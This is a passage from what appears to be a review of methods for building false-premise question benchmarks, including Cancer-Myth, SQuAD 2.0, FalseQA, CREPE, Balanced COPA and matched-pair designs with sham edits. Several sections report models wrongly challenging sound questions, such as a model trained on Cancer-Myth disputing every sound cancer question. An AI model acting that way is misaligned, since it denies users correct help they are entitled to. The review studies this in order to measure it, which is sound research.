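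Weak filters leave some cues that stronger models can find. In SWAG, the model that used only length and predictability was a less effective filter than all four models together. In SNLI, RoBERTa scored 16 points higher on data filtered by an older model than on data it had filtered itself. Part of that gap comes from cues the older model missed, and part comes from RoBERTa's disadvantage on a test filtered against it. With false premises, the gap would also partly reflect factual knowledge, so the filter that lowers scores the most isn't necessarily the best.

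Any filter should delete a fact's planted and sound versions together, as Audit-Prune does with its pairs of answers. If it removes them separately, the facts in the planted items might end up more obscure than those in the sound ones, which would inflate the score. The researcher can also check for damage by asking the model under test about every fact directly. If the model can state 70% of the facts before filtering and 40% of the remaining facts afterwards, the filter has removed a disproportionate share of the facts the model can state, along with the cues.

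### Cancer-Myth, a set selected against models

Le Bras and colleagues tested AFLite on sentence pairs, questions matched with passages, and images, and Namjoo and colleagues tested Audit-Prune on answers. *Cancer-Myth* (2025), the set of patient questions that Wang and colleagues used, shows how selecting questions that models get wrong affects false premises. Zhu, Chen and colleagues, who built the set, kept a question only if a model had failed to notice its false premise.

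They began with 994 myths about the treatment of 127 types of cancer, such as that everyone with colorectal cancer needs a colostomy bag for life. A language model turned each myth into three questions with invented details about the patient. A model then answered each question without any warning, and GPT-4o graded the answer:

- A grade of 1 meant that the answer fully corrected the false premise.
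- A grade of 0 meant that it seemed aware of the problem but didn't correct it clearly or completely.
- A grade of −1 meant that it didn't notice the problem.

Only questions with a grade of −1 entered the dataset. The generator received up to six of them as examples to follow for writing the next questions, along with up to two questions that had been too easy. The process ran three times, with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each writing and answering its own questions.

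The GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude runs yielded 868, 393 and 429 questions, and two handwritten ones brought the total to 1,692. If each run produced three questions for every myth, GPT-4o failed completely on about 29% of its own questions, Gemini on 13% and Claude on 14%. The dataset consists of those failures, so scores on it don't estimate how often models generally miss false premises about cancer.

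After balancing the types of misconception, the team gave 888 questions to cancer physicians, who rejected 303 and kept 585. The physicians checked whether each question contained a false premise and whether the proposed correction was medically sound. Some rejected questions conflicted with the correction. For example, one correction said surgery was not the only option, but the patient was already having surgery on doctors' advice. Others left out details that determine whether the premise is false, such as the patient's age.

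Without the physicians' review, about a third of the benchmark's questions would have been faulty, which is a high rate. Selection probably raised it, since a model can't correct a premise that isn't false and such questions would tend to get a grade of −1. But the effect of selection is unknown because the physicians didn't review a sample of the questions that models had handled well.

On the final set, Gemini 1.5 Pro fully corrected 27.2% of the false premises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19.8%, GPT-4-Turbo 15.4% and GPT-4o 5.8%. GPT-4o's score surprised Zhu, Chen and colleagues. Its failures had supplied just over half of the questions before balancing, while the older GPT-4-Turbo had no part in the selection, so the gap between them may be another case of a test being unfair to its adversary. GPT-4o may also be less inclined to dispute premises. Gemini was an adversary too, yet it scored highest,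 and the questions from its run were the hardest for all the models, so they don't just exploit a peculiarity of Gemini.

Later models offer a fairer test, because the selection couldn't target them directly. In the later version of *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues report that no leading model, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected more than 43% of the false premises. They also added 150 questions that physicians had confirmed were sound. Optimized instructions raised the share corrected to 80%, but a model with those instructions also wrongly reported false premises in 41% of the sound questions.

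This kind of selection removes only the cues that the three models acted on when they answered normally. It doesn't remove patterns that a trained classifier could learn, and it may add some, since the generator kept imitating its earlier successes. The sound questions didn't go through the same selection, which may partly explain why the version of Qwen that Wang and colleagues trained on Cancer-Myth disputed every sound question about cancer.

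The selection may also have favoured facts that models don't know, but this is harder to establish. A model that answers a question about advanced lymphoma by describing palliative care may not know that the disease can be treated at that stage, or it may know and go along with the patient. Wang and colleagues took premises from Cancer-Myth, wrote them as statements and asked models whether they were true. Without reference passages, six models rejected 93% to 100% of 100 false statements, but also 67% to 84% of 116 true ones. Their rejection of the false statements is therefore weak evidence that they knew the facts.

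These rates differ by only 12 to 26 points, and even that difference may partly reflect how the statements were made. The false ones came with the dataset, while Wang and colleagues extracted the true ones by hand. Also, none of the six models was used in the original selection. A more direct check would be to ask GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet an open question about each fact, such as what treatments exist for advanced lymphoma, and compare how often they knew the fact behind the questions they had failed and the questions they had handled well. If the two rates were about equal, the selection would have found cases where the models failed to use their knowledge, rather than cases where they lacked it.

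## Premises written by people, taken from real questions or built in matched pairs

Filtering repairs an existing set of premises. Researchers can also change how they obtain the premises, by having people write them, collecting them from real users, or building each false premise together with a closely matched sound one.

### People against programs

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) compared questions that people wrote with questions that programs generated. Its dataset, SQuAD 2.0, adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to an older set of answerable ones about Wikipedia passages. "Unanswerable" means only that the passage doesn't give the answer, but many of these questions assume something that the passage contradicts, so they closely resemble false-premise questions.

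Crowd workers wrote up to five unanswerable questions per paragraph. Each question had to mention things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, and also mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the treaty, and a careless reader might answer with the act. These requirements prevent a model from rejecting a question just because it shares few words with the paragraph, or because it asks for a company and the paragraph mentions none. The workers also saw the existing answerable questions, which encouraged them to write in the same style.

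Rajpurkar and colleagues then generated unanswerable questions automatically in two ways. One paired an existing question with a different paragraph from the same article. The other edited answerable questions by rule, replacing names and numbers with similar ones and other words with their opposites, which is close to the entity swaps in Zhu and colleagues' dataset. They trained and tested three models on each kind of question, always using the same kind for both. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

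| Model | Written by people | Paired with another paragraph | Edited by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 62.6 | 76.6 | 84.8 |
| DocumentQA | 64.8 | 79.2 | 84.8 |
| DocumentQA with ELMo | 67.6 | 83.0 | 89.6 |

A model gets full credit for declining an unanswerable question and partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right one. A model that declined every question would score about 50. The best model scored only 18 points above that on the human-written questions and 40 points above it on the edited ones.

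The tests used the same answerable questions, so the differences must come from the unanswerable ones. The models had also trained on the kind of question they were tested on, so they could have learned any trace the program left. Such traces probably explain part of the gap. But people also wrote more varied questions, some of which need closer reading, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

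Label errors explain little of the 22-point gap between the best model's scores on human-written and rule-edited questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of the human-written unanswerable questions and found that 7 had answers. Since about half the test questions are labelled unanswerable, errors at that rate would lower a perfect reader's score by about 3.5 points.

### The habits of human writers

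People also often use standard edits when they write false premises, and a program could make much the same ones. Of the 100 questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues checked, 21% swapped a name, number or date, 20% used an antonym, and 9% added or removed a negation.

Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, classified 230 unanswerable questions about 50 SQuAD 2.0 passages. Of these, 21.3% contradicted the passage, as a false premise does. Another 21.3% were what he calls "entity salad", nonsensical combinations of things from the passage or made-up things. One example is "What infinite hierarchy implies that the graph isomorphism problem s NQ-complete?" A model can reject such a question without reading the passage, because no passage could answer it. A further 16.1% asked for the opposite of something in the passage, such as who didn't cause the dissolution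 of the Holy Roman Empire.

The instructions probably encouraged these questions. In QuAC, a set of conversations about Wikipedia text, the people asking questions couldn't see the text. Only 5.5% of the unanswerable questions sampled from QuAC were entity salad, and 71.2% asked for information that the text could plausibly have contained but didn't. But the sample had only 73 unanswerable questions, so 5.5% is four questions. Yatskar also suggests that people confused by very complex information might really ask questions like those in SQuAD 2.0.

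Rewarding writers for fooling other people is one way to discourage such habits. *Fool Me Twice* (2021) describes a set of true and false claims collected through a game, and lists the word pairs that best predict a false claim in this set and in FEVER. FEVER's annotators often falsified a claim by negating it, and its list includes "did not", "was not" and "incapable of". The game's list has pairs such as "is a", "was the" and "Innocent III", which seem to have little to do with falsehood.

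Four of the six strongest pairs in FEVER's training data are also among the six strongest in its development data, which researchers set aside to test models while building them. None of the game's six strongest pairs recur this way. A classifier that learns "did not" from FEVER can therefore use it on new claims, but learning "the second" from the game probably doesn't help.

These lists cover only the strongest pairs of adjacent words, so they don't show how well a trained classifier could do with the game's claims alone. A player who judges one claim at a time will miss a pattern that is only visible across thousands of claims. The reward removes clumsy wording that other players would notice, but it gives writers no reason to avoid such patterns.

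### FalseQA and obvious falsehoods

FalseQA, from Hu and colleagues, contains 2,365 false-premise questions written by people. The team wrote 29 examples and sorted them into eight kinds of error, such as giving a thing a property it lacks or referring to an event that never happened. Twenty annotators then wrote questions of each kind, using a list of everyday words for inspiration. They explained why each premise was false and edited each question as little as possible to make its premise true. The team added these true versions because they expected annotators to fall into a fixed writing style that models could learn.

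FalseQA pairs each false question with a true version, which removes some cues. False questions average 10.6 words and punctuation marks and true ones 10.4, so length barely helps a classifier tell them apart. The pair "List a software that is developed by Edison" and "List a software that is developed by Bill Gates" differs only in the name. But the question about where "the tennis match was launched in the 1200s" became one about where the French Open "was held in 2021". That edit changed the event, the verb and the date, and only the false version has the odd verb "launched". People also wrote the false question first and edited it into the true one, so any traces of editing are in the true questions, where a classifier can use them just as easily.

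A more serious problem is that the falsehoods are obvious. Hu and colleagues required this, because they wanted questions that people find easy and models find hard. Shafiei and colleagues object that recent models handle such questions easily, giving the example of a question about the most common colour of human wings. A model can reject that premise with very general knowledge, which wouldn't help it catch a supervisor's more plausible mistake.

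The best classifier that Hu and colleagues trained on FalseQA reached about 87% accuracy, while the smallest reached 65%. They suggest that larger models know more and are easier to prompt into using what they know. This explanation seems reasonable for facts about wings and eggs, but larger models may also detect subtler cues in the wording, and we can't tell from these accuracies how much each contributed.

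The sound versions also showed how often a model flagged questions that had no false premise. Without examples, one version of GPT-3 flagged 98.5% of the false premises, but its accuracy on the full set was 53.2%, which means it also flagged about 92% of the sound questions. With two pairs of examples, it flagged about 88% of the false premises and 38% of the sound questions.

Even a model trained on matched pairs can wrongly flag sound questions from other sources. After training on all the FalseQA training pairs, the best model wrongly flagged 12.6% of ARC-DA questions. Mixing some ARC-DA questions into the training lowered this to 1.4% and hardly changed accuracy on FalseQA. The model may have learned to recognize ARC-DA questions, just as Wang and colleagues' cancer model apparently learned to recognize where its questions came from, so it could wrongly flag more sound questions from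 a third source. Unlike the cancer model, though, it also had to distinguish sound questions from false ones within FalseQA, where recognizing the source wouldn't help.

### Questions from real users

Real questions avoid the writer's habits because nobody wrote them to be false, but that helps only if the sound questions come from the same source. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) describes SelfAware, a dataset whose 1,032 unanswerable questions come from sites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks, while its 2,337 answerable ones come from three existing question sets. The team chose the answerable questions that were closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. Three analysts also had to agree that each unanswerable question had no answer, so the labels are probably accurate. Neither precaution makes the two groups similar in wording, and Wagner's word counter could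 still separate them well.

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2023) takes its questions, both with and without false presuppositions, from one Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators read each question and its most upvoted comment, decided whether the comment identified a false presupposition, and if so wrote down the presupposition and its correction. This is much less work than researching every premise. In one typical example, someone asks how power plants store current, and the comment explains that they don't store it. About 26% of the 8,466 labelled questions have a false presupposition.

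Two annotators labelled each question independently and agreed 75% of the time. A third settled their disagreements. Since most questions are sound, the two would agree by chance more than half the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.43.

Some of the disagreement is about what the person asking believes. Someone who asks how insects survive the winter with such short lives may or may not assume that every insect has a short life, but CREPE labels the question as making that assumption. The number of false presuppositions found also depends on how strictly they are defined. Yu, Min and colleagues note that another team found them in only 10% of questions from the same forum, because it didn't count comments that rejected a presupposition only in part.

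The labels also depend on what the commenter chose to discuss. If a popular comment answers the question without mentioning its false assumption, the annotators' instructions lead them to label the question as sound. A model that points out the assumption would then be marked down for a false challenge.

Yu, Min and colleagues tested two workers on 186 questions, letting them search the web but not Reddit or Quora. The workers scored 70.9 on macro-F1, an average that gives equal weight to questions with and without false premises, and 85.1 when they were shown the comment. In a sample of 44 errors made without the comment, 43% came from disagreements about what the question assumed or whether it needed correcting, 23% from websites that contradicted each other, and 11% from a wrong label.

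A classifier trained on the questions alone scored 66.9, only 4 points below the workers who searched the web. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa, so some of its score may come from knowledge. But wording probably helped too, even though Wagner's simpler word counter reached an AUROC of only 0.59. Many of the false-presupposition questions describe a paradox, such as how anything can move if every action has an equal and opposite reaction, or why saunas don't burn people if steam has to be at 100 degrees. This form suggests that one of the question's assumptions is wrong, whatever the subject.

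This cue comes from real users rather than researchers, so it isn't a construction artifact. Confused users will keep asking questions in this form, and a model that responds to the form could be useful to them. But such a response would be poor evidence that the model knows why saunas don't burn people. Responding to the form also wouldn't help much when a supervisor makes a mistake without finding anything puzzling.

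(QA)², another set of naturally occurring questions, comes from popular search-engine queries, according to Daswani and colleagues. Some of its labels depend on the date. Shafiei and colleagues cite "When is Steven Universe Season 5 coming to Hulu?" Its premise was false only while no such release was planned, so a correct label could later become wrong.

Daswani and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether questions from (QA)² and from their own name-swapped set contained a false assumption. After seeing four examples, it judged 74% of the (QA)² questions correctly, compared with 60% of the simpler swapped questions and 67% of those that take several steps. They conclude that false assumptions about rarely discussed subjects are harder to detect. The popular queries in (QA)² tend to concern better-known facts, but they are also worded differently from the swapped questions, so the comparison can't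 show how much of the gap comes from the facts.

The main drawback of using real questions is that the researcher can't choose which fact is false, move it to a subject the tested model knows, or make it something the person asking couldn't have checked. Many of CREPE's errors are also general misunderstandings, such as confusion about Newton's third law, so it is hard to find a single direct question that tests whether the model knows the relevant fact. Shafiei and colleagues also note that most of the questions are about science and technology.

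The answers are also public. CREPE's labelled questions date from 2018 and 2019, and the comments that correct them are on the same pages. Yu, Min and colleagues barred their models from looking things up on Reddit or Quora, but they couldn't prevent later developers from training on those pages. A current model may have been trained on both the question and its correction. Such a model has learned the fact in some sense, but its score is weak evidence of how it would treat a mistake that nobody has discussed online.

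### Mirrored items

Building pairs is usually the best option for a researcher who wants control. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) applies this idea to COPA, which gives a situation and asks which of two statements is its more likely cause or effect. A RoBERTa model that saw only the two statements chose correctly 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Words as ordinary as "a" and "was" appeared more often in the right statements than in the wrong ones.

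To build Balanced COPA, five people wrote a mirrored version of each of COPA's 500 training items. They kept the two possible answers and wrote a new situation that made the wrong one right. In one original item, a stain came out of a shirt, and the likely cause is that someone bleached the shirt rather than patched it. In the mirrored item, the shirt no longer has a hole, so patching is the likely cause. Every answer in the combined set is right once and wrong once, so no word or phrase in the answers can predict by itself which one is right.

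The evaluation used the original COPA test set, split into 190 easy items that the statements-only model had solved and 310 hard ones that it hadn't.

| Model and training data | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, original COPA | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT, Balanced COPA | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, original COPA | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa, Balanced COPA | 88.9% | 89.0% |

After training on Balanced COPA, both models did about equally well on easy and hard items. BERT lost 9 points on the easy items and gained 2.5 on the hard ones, which suggests that it had relied on the cues but could partly do without them. The larger size of Balanced COPA can't explain the whole change. It is twice as large as the original, but when BERT trained on only half of it, the gap between easy and hard items was 4 points, compared with 12 after training on the original.

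Mirroring made the items slightly less clear. In samples of 100, the majority answer from three crowd workers was right for every original item and for 97% of the balanced ones. The workers' agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.973 to 0.798. Each new situation has to fit two statements written by someone else for another purpose, and some of the resulting items are tricky on a first reading.

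### How a matched pair can still leak

Syn-(QA)2 applies a similar principle to false premises. Each of its 1,812 pairs has a sound question and one with a false premise, differing in a single name. The pairing helps identify models that dispute everything. Llama-2-70B usually reported a false assumption whether or not there was one, and its accuracy with four examples in the prompt was exactly 50%. GPT-4's 60% accuracy on the simpler questions means that it challenged false premises 20 percentage points more often than sound ones.

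But the pairs are balanced only for what the two questions share. The name swapped into the false version may rarely appear with the other name in the question. Mirroring the names doesn't remove this cue. In the earlier example of Lennon and Bach with their cities exchanged, a model that knows only which names usually appear together would get all four questions right.

A true-to-true swap targets this cue. It is a sham edit that changes a name, like the earlier one from New York City to Manhattan, but ideally it creates a pairing that readers wouldn't expect. For example, the Hungarian composer Béla Bartók spent most of his career in Budapest but died in New York, while his friend and fellow composer Zoltán Kodály died in Budapest. Replacing "John Lennon" with "Béla Bartók" in the New York question leaves its premise true, while replacing it with "Zoltán Kodály" makes it false.

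These two composers and two cities give a much better set of four:

| Question | Premise | Pairing | A model that uses only the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where in Budapest did Kodály die? | True | Common | Accepts it, correctly |
| Where in Budapest did Bartók die? | False | Common | Accepts it, wrongly |
| Where in New York City did Bartók die? | True | Less common | Disputes it, wrongly |
| Where in New York City did Kodály die? | False | Rare | Disputes it, correctly |

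The model now disputes one of the two false premises and one of the two true ones, so the difference between its hit rate and its false-challenge rate is zero, compared with 100 points for Lennon and Bach. The true-to-true swap raises q towards p, and including a false premise with a familiar pairing lowers p.

The balance isn't perfect. Bartók lived in New York for his last few years, so texts probably mention him with the city more often than they mention Kodály with it. A model sensitive to small differences in how common pairings are could still use this one. A researcher could reduce the difference by choosing true and false swaps whose names appear together about equally often in a large body of text. Some difference will often remain, because a true fact gives texts a reason to mention the two names together.

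Surprising true facts are also scarce, and models may know fewer of them. If a model doesn't know where Bartók died, it may dispute the sound question out of ignorance rather than because of the swap. The researcher would first need to check that the model can state each fact, as Yuan and colleagues did. This check matters more here than with ordinary controls because the researcher has chosen facts that run against what the model would guess.

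### Sham edits in practice

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, used sham edits to test whether an automated judge of research proposals responds to real flaws or just to signs that someone has rewritten the text. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads two proposals and picks the better one or declares a tie.

They took 20 proposals and edited one part of each at a time: its grounding in earlier papers, its main measurement, or the result that would prove it wrong. One edit introduced a realistic flaw. A sham edit rewrote the same part in a matching style without making it worse. The judge compared each edited version with the original, in both orders, which gave 40 comparisons per part for each kind of edit. The team then calculated

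adjusted preference = share won by the original against the flawed version − share won by the original against the sham version

This is the same subtraction as hits minus false challenges. The judge declared a tie in all 120 comparisons with sham edits, so rewriting alone evidently didn't affect the judge, and nothing had to be subtracted. The adjusted preference was 0.55 for grounding, 0.775 for the measurement and 0.537 for the disproving result, and averaged 0.621 overall.

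That conclusion depends on how well the two kinds of edit match, and matching them was hard. For 8 of the 20 proposals, the team had to use reserve templates because a flaw or a sham edit had seemed unnatural. Two automated validators agreed only 66% of the time on which part of a proposal an edit had damaged. In a blind check for signs of editing, only 14 of 362 responses named a side as edited, but 13 of those were right, so a few of the flawed versions may have had a recognizable style.

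The judge also had an easier task than a model tested on false premises, because it received both the original and the edited version and could detect that a sham edit had left the meaning unchanged. A model that receives only "Where in New York City did Bartók die?" has no original to compare it with. Sham edits may therefore cause more false challenges in such a test than they did here, which is a good reason to include them.

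### Choosing between the remedies

The remedies fail in different places, and none is best on every count.

| Source of the premises | Cues that remain | Quality of the labels | Cost | Control over the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write them | Nonsense, stock edits, obvious falsehoods | 7% to 11% of the sampled unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 had answers | Low per question, but each needs a writer | Moderate |
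| Real users ask them | Paradoxical phrasing, topic | 75% initial agreement in CREPE | Free questions, but two or three annotators for each | Very little |
| Pairs that differ by a false swap | Unusual pairings, impossible dates, awkward joins | Good if people check each pair | A program makes them, but 40% of the simpler swaps in Syn-(QA)2 failed the check | High |
| Pairs with true-to-true swaps added | Impossible dates, any mismatch between the true and false swaps | Good, but both kinds of swap need checking | Highest, because suitable facts are scarce | High |

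Paying people to write questions is fairly cheap. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid $10.50 an hour and asked workers to spend seven minutes on each paragraph, which comes to about 25 cents a question if a worker wrote five questions for each. Checking that a premise is false costs more, but every method requires it.

Real questions are hard to replace for measuring how often a model will correct ordinary users, and their natural cues belong in that test. Testing whether a model uses one particular fact requires matched pairs, preferably with true-to-true swaps. The two approaches can be combined. CREPE shows what kinds of mistakes people make, such as assuming a cause that isn't there or treating a tendency as a rule. A researcher could plant mistakes of those kinds in facts that the model has already stated correctly, then have people rewrite the stiff questions. The sound versions need the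 same rewriting, because polishing only the false ones would create a new artifact.
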